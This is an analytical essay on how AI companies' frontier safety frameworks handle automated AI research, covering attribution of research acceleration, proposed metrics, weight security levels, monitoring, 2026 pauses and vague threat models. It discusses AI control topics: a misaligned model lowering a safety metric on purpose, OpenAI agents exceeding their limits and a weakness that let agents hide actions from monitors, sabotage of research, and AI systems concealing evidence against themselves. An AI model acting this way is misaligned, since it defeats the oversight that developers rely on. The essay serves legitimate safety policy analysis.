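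The calculation understates Claude's effect on research in one way, because Claude presumably also speeds up much of the work that people still lead and may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It overstates the effect in another, because people supervise the work that Claude leads, and much of that work may have little influence on the next model. Research from August improves models that finish training months later, so the share of work that Claude leads can rise steeply well before any index of ability rises in response.

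Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the index. This may be the only practical method with so many tasks to classify, and using the same raters throughout makes the trend easier to interpret. But a model may misjudge how much of a result was due to AI, and successive versions may misjudge it in different ways. If the company ever uses the figure to decide whether stronger safeguards apply, it will also have to consider whether a misaligned model could lower it on purpose. Having people independently rate a random sample would help with all of these problems.

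### Progress without AI

Anthropic's threshold depends on how much AI contributes to the pace of progress, because extra staff or chips can also raise the pace without creating the feedback loop that worries the company.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 12 points a year on some index and now gain 20. Over the same period, the company hired many researchers and bought far more chips. If those additions alone would have raised the pace to 15 points a year, AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast as it would have been. But if ideas had become so much harder to find that the pace would have fallen to 9 points even with the additions, AI has more than doubled it. The company's records would be identical in both cases, so the answer depends entirely on how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

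In April, Anthropic tried to avoid this difficulty by looking first at the overall pace. It reasoned that if there is no acceleration, AI can't have caused any, so the company has to look for causes only when it sees acceleration. This is usually right, but it fails when AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, a case that Anthropic excluded from the threshold in July.

When a company sees its progress accelerate, it can trace the acceleration to particular discoveries and ask whether people or AI made them. Anthropic explained the jump to Mythos Preview this way. The method works well if a few large ideas are responsible and staff remember where they came from, but it tends to miss many small contributions from AI. If AI finds bugs quickly enough for a researcher to try five ideas a week instead of three, and the fifth one works, the researcher will probably get the credit.

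Another method is to estimate how much the extra chips and staff should have contributed and attribute the rest to AI. The amount attributed to AI then also includes luck and any errors in the estimate. In the autumn, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration then under way at Anthropic, which differs sharply from the company's explanation in April. Both could be correct, since they concern different periods, but the difference is large enough that relying on either figure alone is risky.

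A randomised trial would be the cleanest way to measure AI's effect on the pace of research. Researchers have run such trials on individual tasks, with some people using AI and others not. They can't run one on a whole company, because no developer will give up AI for a year to see how much its progress slows. The comparison also gets harder as staff lose the habit of working without AI.

### OpenAI's research intern and Google's own progress

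In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, OpenAI wrote that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But its agents still needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

These claims are compatible because an agent may do in an afternoon what takes a person several days, and an intern can be useful while still needing help. However, the figure covers only successful tasks, so it excludes those that failed even with help. It also doesn't distinguish a quick clarification from help that kept the task from failing.

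An AI system with an intern's abilities also falls short of the wording of OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which compares a model's impact with that of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. But thousands of tireless interns might have more impact than one experienced assistant per researcher, so OpenAI could reach High without any single agent matching a mid-career engineer. To check whether it had, OpenAI would have to compare its researchers' output with what they achieved in 2024, and would again have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that has changed.

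Google DeepMind uses its own progress as evidence, on the grounds that nobody else is likely to try much harder. This has an advantage over benchmarks because it tests the model together with the code, tools and colleagues that real research involves.

Judging a model by its effect on Google's own research would mislead the company if it were slow to adopt its models, perhaps because of strict access rules or old habits. A smaller rival that had reorganised its research around AI agents might get more out of the same model. The evidence also comes late, because models improve research only after people have used them for a while. The assessment of internal automation in Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon could help reveal slow adoption if the company repeats it for later models.

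### Better measurements

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Chan and colleagues do not expect any single metric to establish whether AI is speeding up progress or weakening oversight, so they chose metrics that can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

| Source of the data | What to record |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; how it compares with people and with mixed teams; how often oversight catches a model that has orders to sabotage research; misaligned behaviour in tests; the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score |
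| Surveys | How much staff think AI helps them; how far AI shapes high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work, sorted by how closely people reviewed it; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| The organisation | The number of researchers and the spread in their performance; how the company divides its computing power; the share of research spending that goes on computing power; a list of what AI may do without approval |

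Several of these would have helped in the cases above. Software that tracks researchers' time could show whether they are moving from writing code to directing agents, without relying on their memory. A record of defects could show whether faster work was also worse. Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects became more common, though either change alone might be harmless.

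Other metrics are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A company that automates research might need fewer researchers, but it may keep hiring until shortly before full automation, because people often become more valuable while they are still the bottleneck. A stable number of researchers is therefore poor evidence that little has changed.

The metrics do not remove the attribution problem. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring gains in efficiency does not reveal their cause, which may be better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. Figures on staff and computing power would narrow the range of plausible explanations, because an outsider could at least check how much those inputs had grown. In its review of the Opus 4.6 evidence, METR similarly suggested that Anthropic track its research spending and the efficiency of its algorithms.

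Chan and colleagues want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research. A company could ask both groups of researchers the same survey questions or test models on both kinds of task. Comparing the results would help show whether protection is falling behind capabilities, which none of the three companies' research thresholds measures.

Surveys and benchmark results are inexpensive to produce and contain little sensitive information, so companies already publish some of them. Information on how AI influences major decisions could reveal a company's strategy, and a list of sabotage attempts could damage its reputation and expose weaknesses. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report such data confidentially to governments, which could combine the figures from several companies before sharing them.

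## Do the safeguards address the harms described?

The companies have detailed plans for protecting model weights and monitoring their AI agents. Their plans include much less that would slow research if safeguards fell behind, and very little that would stop a developer or a state from using a research lead to gain power.

| Route to harm | Safeguard meant to interrupt it | What it leaves uncovered |
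|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Security at SL3 or SL4, or OpenAI's High standard | Top-priority operations by the strongest states, leaks of research methods, and theft from a less careful rival |
| Research that people cannot check | Safety cases, monitoring and alignment assessments | Evidence that AI systems may have influenced, and ordinary errors that nobody notices |
| Progress that outruns safeguards | OpenAI's halt at Critical, Anthropic's commitments about competitors, and Google DeepMind's approval of high-risk uses | A close race, and acceleration that stays below the thresholds |
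| A sudden shift in power | Controls on insiders, which Anthropic recommends | A company or government that uses its lead as it intended |

### What RAND's security levels should resist

RAND (2024) based its scale on interviews with 32 experts and on published records of real attacks. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, and defined each security level by the attackers it should stop.

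| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying them difficult, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
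| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connection for weights that are not serving users, very few trusted suppliers, and eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights of a frontier model are large. If the weights took up two terabytes and the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

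RAND wrote that achieving SL5 is "currently not possible". It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. AI companies need internet connections to serve their customers. RAND recommended developing hardware that would let a model answer requests without exposing its weights, and expected that companies would also need help from national security agencies. It left out measures that would need novel research, so SL5 probably requires money and years of engineering.

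Others have since started planning for SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set out what the level requires of data centres, and IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach it. Current security is probably far lower. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

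Google DeepMind's recommendation for automated research and Anthropic's for the industry both stop at about SL4, which is not meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. This leaves a gap where theft would be most dangerous, because a large state with its own AI industry would gain the most from a model that can automate research and might well make stealing one a top priority. Even SL4 may not stop all the attacks it is meant to stop. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how well security measures work. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

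Automating research also makes the higher security levels harder to reach. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. A company that automates its research, however, gives thousands of AI agents access to code and computing clusters. Most of these agents don't need to read the weights, but each one that can run code nearby gives an attacker another possible way to reach the weights.

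Weight security also does little to protect research methods. A later RAND report describes methods as far harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer cannot memorise a model's weights but can remember how the company trained it. If automated research produces better methods quickly, a rival with plenty of chips might need only the methods.

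### One secure company among several

Suppose two companies have equally capable research models. Over a year, a state has a 60% chance of stealing the first company's model and a 10% chance of stealing the second's. If the attempts are independent, the state has a 64% chance of getting at least one model. The second company then spends heavily on security and cuts its risk to 1%, but the state's overall chance falls only to about 60%. If the first company had instead cut its risk to 10%, the overall chance would have fallen to 19%.

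RAND points out that once a developer has made a model public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. Securing a rival's equivalent model then has little value too, since a thief could download the public one instead.

The argument is weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because someone who steals from a company that is behind gets a worse model. Strong security also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere, whatever other companies do. The leader therefore has good reasons to reach SL4 before its rivals, although most of the protection against theft comes from improving security at the least secure company.

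### Keeping people in control of the research

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue from evidence that a particular use is acceptably safe, rather than go ahead until a test reveals a danger. Reviewers can then look for weak points in the argument. Engineers already use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI doubts that AI developers can easily match their rigour, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

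Internal monitoring is meant to catch harmful behaviour while people can still stop it. It depends on monitorability, OpenAI's term for how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's actions and written reasoning. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. Before giving a model more access, a company uses alignment assessments to find out whether it tends to deceive people or sabotage their work.

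OpenAI combines these safeguards with limits on what a model can access. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It relies more on alignment once the model has broader access. Research agents need broad access to be useful, so a company has to trust their alignment more as it hands over more research to them.

OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits several times in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but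 the reviewers had not checked the fixes. A safety case written before that review could have relied on monitoring that agents could evade.

### When AI systems supply the evidence

As companies automate more research, AI systems write the evaluation software, run the tests and decide which results people see. A misaligned system could use this work to hide evidence against itself. Even an honest system may miss a fault in its successor if it has the same fault.

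Adding more AI monitors helps only if they fail in different ways. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of sabotage attempts. If their failures are independent, 1% of attempts get past both. If both come from the same model and miss the same attempts, 10% still get through, but the company has more confidence in its monitoring.

People are more independent, but they can check very few records. If one record in a thousand contained sabotage and people read 50 random records a week, they would come across an example about once every 20 weeks, and they might not recognise it. Anthropic's staff also read about 50 records a week, but only ones that monitors have flagged, which is much more efficient as long as the monitors are trustworthy.

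Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for this situation but has not specified what evidence would meet them. It expects to be able to show that its own systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but it gives no guarantee, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Outside assessors could break the circle if they can examine the original records themselves. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

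- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims cover much of what a company would have to show to rule out a misalignment cycle. But six people cannot inspect much of a frontier company's research, and the terms limit what they can publish. Apollo may use information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

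### Power at the leading company

All these safeguards could work as intended while a company used its research systems to gain power over everyone else. Anthropic's proposed controls on insiders address this risk most directly, but they are a recommendation to the industry. The central logs in Anthropic's own plan would restrain the people in charge only if someone else could act on the records.

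OpenAI argues that commercial rivalry limits the concentration of power, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That is plausible while several companies remain close in capability, but the same rivalry makes it harder for any of them to slow down. A company's policy also cannot bind a government that takes control of the research.

### Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment

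Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping this commitment. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also said that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards later models would need, and cited RAND's judgement about SL5.

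Anthropic could have kept the commitment by defining its later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this option because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also acknowledged that the old design had worked in one respect, because it led the company to develop stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse. A firm commitment was therefore useful when the company could meet it with reasonable effort.

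Its main argument is that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful company will lose its chance to study the most advanced models and make them safer.

Critics such as Mowshowitz can accept that stopping alone has drawbacks, but every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. The argument is also weaker for short pauses than for long ones. According to Amodei, the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A leading company that paused for several weeks would therefore lose some of its advantage, while one that paused for a year could fall behind almost everyone.

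Anthropic has made the argument somewhat harder to abuse. If industry-wide risk from AI systems is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with theirs in a Risk Report. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

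### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in only two cases, when it is clearly ahead and when every relevant competitor has contained the risk. Both promises depend on knowing what other companies are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information.

The first promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similar model. Anthropic will seldom have such evidence if the leading companies are only a few months apart. When the promise does apply, it offers some protection against a sudden shift in power, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic would have to argue that it had contained the risk along the lines of its industry recommendations, which include the controls on insiders.

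The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model, so one secretive or careless company is enough to keep the promise from applying. If Anthropic had four such competitors and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence that each was safe, it would have only a 41% chance of getting that evidence for all four, assuming the chances were independent.

If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic also commits to making a serious effort to match it, but does not promise to delay development in the meantime.

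### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to slow down. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. In September, after another incident, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed training on October 1 with tighter security.

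Three days before training resumed, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. It called a full safety case the "aspirational north star" for this documentation, and was still working on a framework to make the practice a rule. By November 18, it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

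In a September essay, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown so that safety measures could catch up. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

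With the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Some coverage described the delay as a pause in releases. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident led to it and that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety has not improved enough by January.

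A six-week pause offsets only a small part of the acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all its progress had doubled in speed and the company stopped all work for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. It would have to stop for half the year to return to its old pace. The actual pause covers only pretraining, and smaller-scale research continues.

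The delay may help more by making time for safety and security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. These measures mainly address theft and loss of oversight.

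### Framework rules and one-off decisions

| 2026 | Decision or proposal | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses frontier training | Partly, because of Astra's possible Critical rating in cybersecurity |
| September | Amodei calls for a slowdown | No |
| September to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Not clearly; it acted after an incident |
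| September 28 | OpenAI proposes safety documentation before frontier training continues | No; OpenAI was still writing the rules |
| November 16 | OpenAI agrees to outside assessments | No |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays pretraining | Not clearly; its policy allows such a delay |
| November 30 | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | No |

OpenAI's pauses were unrelated to its thresholds for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's delay came 20 days after it declared its research threshold met, but its plan for that threshold does not include a delay. These decisions show that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to, but they are weak evidence that it would do so again if a competitor were about to overtake it.

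Amodei wants the law to require some of these safeguards. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, which would cover automated research better than rules about releases. He also proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". That would tie the pace of development to the state of the safeguards. Anthropic's own policy does this only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

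OpenAI also wants rules that apply to everyone, and cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Its proposal to limit how far AI surpasses people does not specify who would enforce the limits.

It would also be hard to apply. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are difficult to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become a much better researcher without its perplexity score showing it, and OpenAI would have to rely on its other evaluations to detect the improvement. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

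## Are the threat models too vague?

People who call the companies' threat models vague may be making any of three criticisms. The first is that a threshold is too imprecise for anyone to tell when a company has reached it. The second is that steps are missing between faster research and harm, which makes it hard to check whether the safeguards would prevent the harm. The third is that the company doesn't estimate how likely or how large the harm is, and so can't show that its safeguards are enough.

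A framework can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Anthropic's 2024 threshold of roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute was precise, but the company did not name an attacker or a victim. OpenAI gives a number for the pace of research that counts as Critical but says little about how people would then lose control. Google DeepMind explains fairly well why a stolen research model would be dangerous, but does not say how much acceleration counts as substantial.

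Naming the final harm, as Amazon does, doesn't explain how automating AI research would lead to it. Amazon's tests also measure only the first part of that process. For *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Amazon ran Nova Premier on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning engineering tasks. A high score would show that the model is good at engineering, but would be little evidence of whether its successors would help anyone build a weapon.

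### What a complete threat model would contain

A complete threat model would specify the actor, the actor's starting capability, the sequence of events, the time available to respond, and the severity and likelihood of the harm. It would also describe what evidence would show the model to be wrong.

Much of this list resembles a standard Anthropic once set for itself. Version 2.2 of its policy required the company to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threats, including the actors, their methods, the abilities they would need from a model, and the types of harm. The company also had to argue that it had not overlooked any other threat that carried substantial risk.

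The table applies the list to one route, in which someone steals a research model's weights and uses them to develop a stronger model.

| Part of the threat model | What the frameworks supply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Google DeepMind: anyone with enough computing power, possibly an AI system. Anthropic: any user or team, even with a leading state's backing. OpenAI: intruders and malicious insiders. | How many chips and skilled staff the thief would need |
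| Starting capability | A model at the company's own threshold | How much the thief could do without the company's tools and records |
| Sequence of events | Google DeepMind: the thief builds models with abilities far beyond its other thresholds | How the thief would train the stronger model, and how that model would cause harm |
| Time to respond | Google DeepMind expects the thief to advance quickly | How long the thief would need, and how soon the company would notice |
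| Severity | OpenAI: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic: examples such as the destabilisation of global systems. | How much harm this particular route would cause |
| Likelihood | No estimate | The chance of a theft, and of each later step |
| Evidence against it | None | A result that would lead the company to relax its security |

The missing time estimate matters because the time a thief needs to train a stronger model limits what anyone could do after a theft. Suppose the thief needs nine months and the developer takes four months to notice the theft. That leaves five months to warn governments and prepare defences. If using the stolen model cuts the thief's time to five months, only one month is left. A speed-up of less than two times has then reduced the time to respond by four-fifths.

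A company could also say what evidence would change its assessment. Google DeepMind expects much of the acceleration to depend on workflows that a thief would not get, and it could test this by giving an independent team a research model's weights without the company's internal tools. If the team made little progress in six months, theft by a small group would look less dangerous. The result would be weaker evidence about theft by a state, which could use far more people and chips.

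### Would a probability help?

Likelihood is the hardest item on the list to supply. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of stealing the weights in a given year. If it succeeds, it has a 30% chance of using them effectively, then a 30% chance of developing a far more dangerous model before others can defend themselves, and then a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 0.09% chance of catastrophe per year, or about one in 1,100.

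Nobody knows any of these numbers well. The annual risk would be about one in 90,000 if each were a third as large, and about one in 14 if each were three times as large. A company that published only the central figure would give a false impression of precision.

The exercise would still be useful, because critics could then dispute a particular step instead of the whole scenario. It would also show that some decisions don't depend on the uncertain numbers. For example, halving the chance of theft halves the total risk, whatever the other figures are. But the company cannot learn from such a wide range whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for handling this kind of uncertainty with Bayesian networks, which link events so that new evidence about one updates the estimates for the others.

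Anthropic does give a qualitative estimate of the risk outside its framework. According to METR (2026), the company's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the catastrophic risk from its current models automating research in any field was "very low". That estimate covers only those models, so it doesn't show how dangerous a model past the threshold would be.

A company will also probably underestimate the likelihood of a harm if its threat model leaves out one way the harm could happen, however carefully it assesses the rest. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks substantial acceleration before research is fully automated, which could add to the threat.

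### The comparison with biological weapons

The companies describe biological threats in more detail. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon. It would compare what these people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. The threshold therefore specifies an actor, a starting skill level, a baseline and a time limit.

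A higher threshold covered help for state programmes. A model would reach that threshold if it enabled a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to approach the abilities of a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces, concerns how much a model helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human help. For self-improvement, OpenAI describes a fast research programme but does not say who would be harmed.

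The contrast is weaker at Google DeepMind. Its biological threshold specifies actors with low to medium resources and depends on whether a model would add to the expected harm in certain "reference scenarios", which the definition does not describe.

xAI gives the most detailed biological threat model in any of the twelve frameworks. It breaks the design of a weapon into five steps and names outside bodies that contributed, including RAND and the US standards agency NIST. A safeguard can then target a particular step.

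Threat models for AI research automation are vaguer than those for biological weapons partly because the harm is harder to study. With biological weapons, researchers can give one group of novices a model and another only the internet, then compare their work, as Anthropic did in trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The steps needed to make a known pathogen are also fairly well understood. But nobody has seen a model doing AI research design a dangerous successor, and the harm would depend on what that successor could do. Companies can therefore describe the sequence of events and its severity only in outline.

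That excuse doesn't apply to everything in the table. A company could use its own experience of running models to estimate how many chips a thief would need. It could state how soon it expects to notice a theft, or name a result that would make it reconsider. RAND has already listed 38 ways to steal weights, and Forethought's researchers have published rough forecasts of how fast automated research might go. The companies could combine such work into a scenario and label it as uncertain.

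The lack of probabilities is harder to blame on the subject, since the companies don't publish them for biology either.

Companies may have done some of this threat modeling privately. OpenAI says it keeps a threat model, approved by its Safety Advisory Group, for each category it tracks, so outsiders cannot tell whether its account of self-improvement lacks detail or is just unpublished. But secrecy does not easily explain why the companies have published more about biology, since details about pathogens are at least as dangerous to publish as a general account of how automated research could go wrong.

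### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The broadest test of these complaints is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions, and each area counts for a quarter of the total score.

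A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, with five levels in between. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher made the first assessment of each area, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, slightly above the median of 18%. A company that copied the best practices in the industry would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

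Several of the criteria correspond closely to the three complaints.

| Complaint | Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise threshold | Defines risk thresholds in words | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Imprecise threshold | Defines risk thresholds in numbers | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Missing steps | Models how risks lead to harm | 29% | 18% | 13% |
| No likelihood or size | Sets the maximum risk it will accept | 7% | 16% | 4% |
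| No likelihood or size | Shows that safeguards keep risk below that maximum | 10% | 25% | 50% |

All three companies did worst on stating how much risk they would accept. A full answer would give both a probability and a severity, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage, but no company gave one. OpenAI received some credit because it defines severe harm in numbers, but it does not say what chance of that harm would be too high.

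Anthropic's lead on risk modelling comes mostly from a plan for outsiders to validate its threat modelling for security, which did not extend to its main risk areas. The score is weighted 40% for the risk models a company publishes, 40% for its method and 20% for checks by outsiders. All three companies scored 25% for the models themselves. Without credit for the validation plan, Anthropic would have scored about 19%, almost the same as OpenAI.

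Stelling and colleagues commented on AI research but did not score it separately. They found Anthropic's 1,000-fold test quite precise but objected that the company did not explain how it would measure the growth. They singled out OpenAI's fivefold pace as a rare numerical threshold, and marked Google DeepMind down for removing its example of a doubling. Google DeepMind scored 50% in the last row of the table, the highest of any company, largely because it explained why a stolen research model would need stronger security.

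Meta and xAI scored highest on risk modelling (41% and 31%), but neither had a threshold for automated AI research. A company can therefore look thorough by describing in detail the threats it includes and omitting the one that is hardest to describe.

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and both companies have since replaced those versions. OpenAI apparently has not replaced the version SaferAI scored.

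SaferAI also acknowledges that its scores have limits. They measure whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good, so a company could score well with a precise threshold that is far too high. A company may also do more than it publishes, or less than it promises. Scoring takes judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. AI Lab Watch, which also considers a company's conduct outside its framework, gave Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave it 21%.

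The SaferAI study cites similar criticisms from other researchers. Matteo Pistillo found that companies define thresholds unclearly and inconsistently, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh discussed how hard it is to measure what the thresholds describe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that companies often fail to say whether they are assessing a model alone or in a particular setting. The paper is about cyber and weapons risks, but the point applies even more strongly to AI research, where the same model could transform research at one company and barely help another that has few chips.

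The paper also warns that companies may gradually accept greater danger if they compare each new model with earlier AI systems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's baselines for AI research mostly avoid this problem, but Google DeepMind's "historical rates" may not.

### Can a test be too precise too early?

Companies can reply that a precise test may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's experience supports this, since its models outgrew its research benchmarks. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic also never justified its earlier checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. If it had committed to halting development at that checkpoint, it might have stopped without good reason, which would have made it harder to persuade anyone to stop when a halt was warranted.

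However, companies have sometimes changed precise rules at convenient moments. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for hacking ability. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. Anthropic relaxed its requirement for security against insiders one week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed to meet the requirement. According to the study, Anthropic did not justify the change.

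Either change might have been correct, but the company that benefited from the change also decided whether to make it. Vague terms make this problem worse, because a company that has never written down a test can interpret "substantially" one way this year and another way next year without any visible revision.

A company can keep a test flexible without leaving it to the managers who want to release a model. Magic requires its board's approval, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety, before it changes the benchmarks it uses as thresholds. A company can also publish its reasons for each change, as Anthropic did at length for version 3.0. If it doubts a test, it can leave a wide margin between the score that prompts action and the level it considers dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies differ in the margins they use.

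The reply is therefore a good argument for provisional tests that a company can replace, but a much weaker one for having no test at all.

### Too many outcomes to list

Google DeepMind could say that critics who demand a complete path to harm misunderstand its claim, which is that research ability makes many harms more likely. Any list of outcomes would therefore leave some out, and might encourage the company to prepare only for those listed.

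A detailed threat model can be too narrow. In Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the more detailed threshold for new biological weapons considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering nothing else. A model might instead help in a way that doesn't depend on expertise, and a company using this definition could overlook it.

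But a company can work through a few examples without claiming that they are the only ones. It can also be specific about how faster research makes other harms more likely, even if it can't predict which harm will follow. Suppose the safety review of a new model takes ten weeks. Reviewers can keep up if a new generation arrives every 20 weeks, but if one arrives every eight weeks, they fall two weeks further behind with each generation and are ten weeks behind after five. A company could say that acceleration becomes dangerous when this backlog starts to grow.

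Outsiders could check a claim like that and might find it wrong, for instance if AI tools cut the review to four weeks. A bare statement that acceleration reduces society's ability to manage risk is much harder to disprove. It also lets the company decide by itself when the reduction is serious and whether its safeguards have helped.

### What companies could specify now

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards it will then need. This is candid and probably correct. If a company invented a detailed test merely to satisfy its critics, they could easily check the results, but the results would not be useful.

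Insisting on complete threat models could also backfire. Cohere left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework partly because studies of them often lack "clear theoretical threat models". If every company followed that rule, all of them would ignore the dangers people understand least. Attaching a threshold to an incomplete threat model is better than ignoring the danger.

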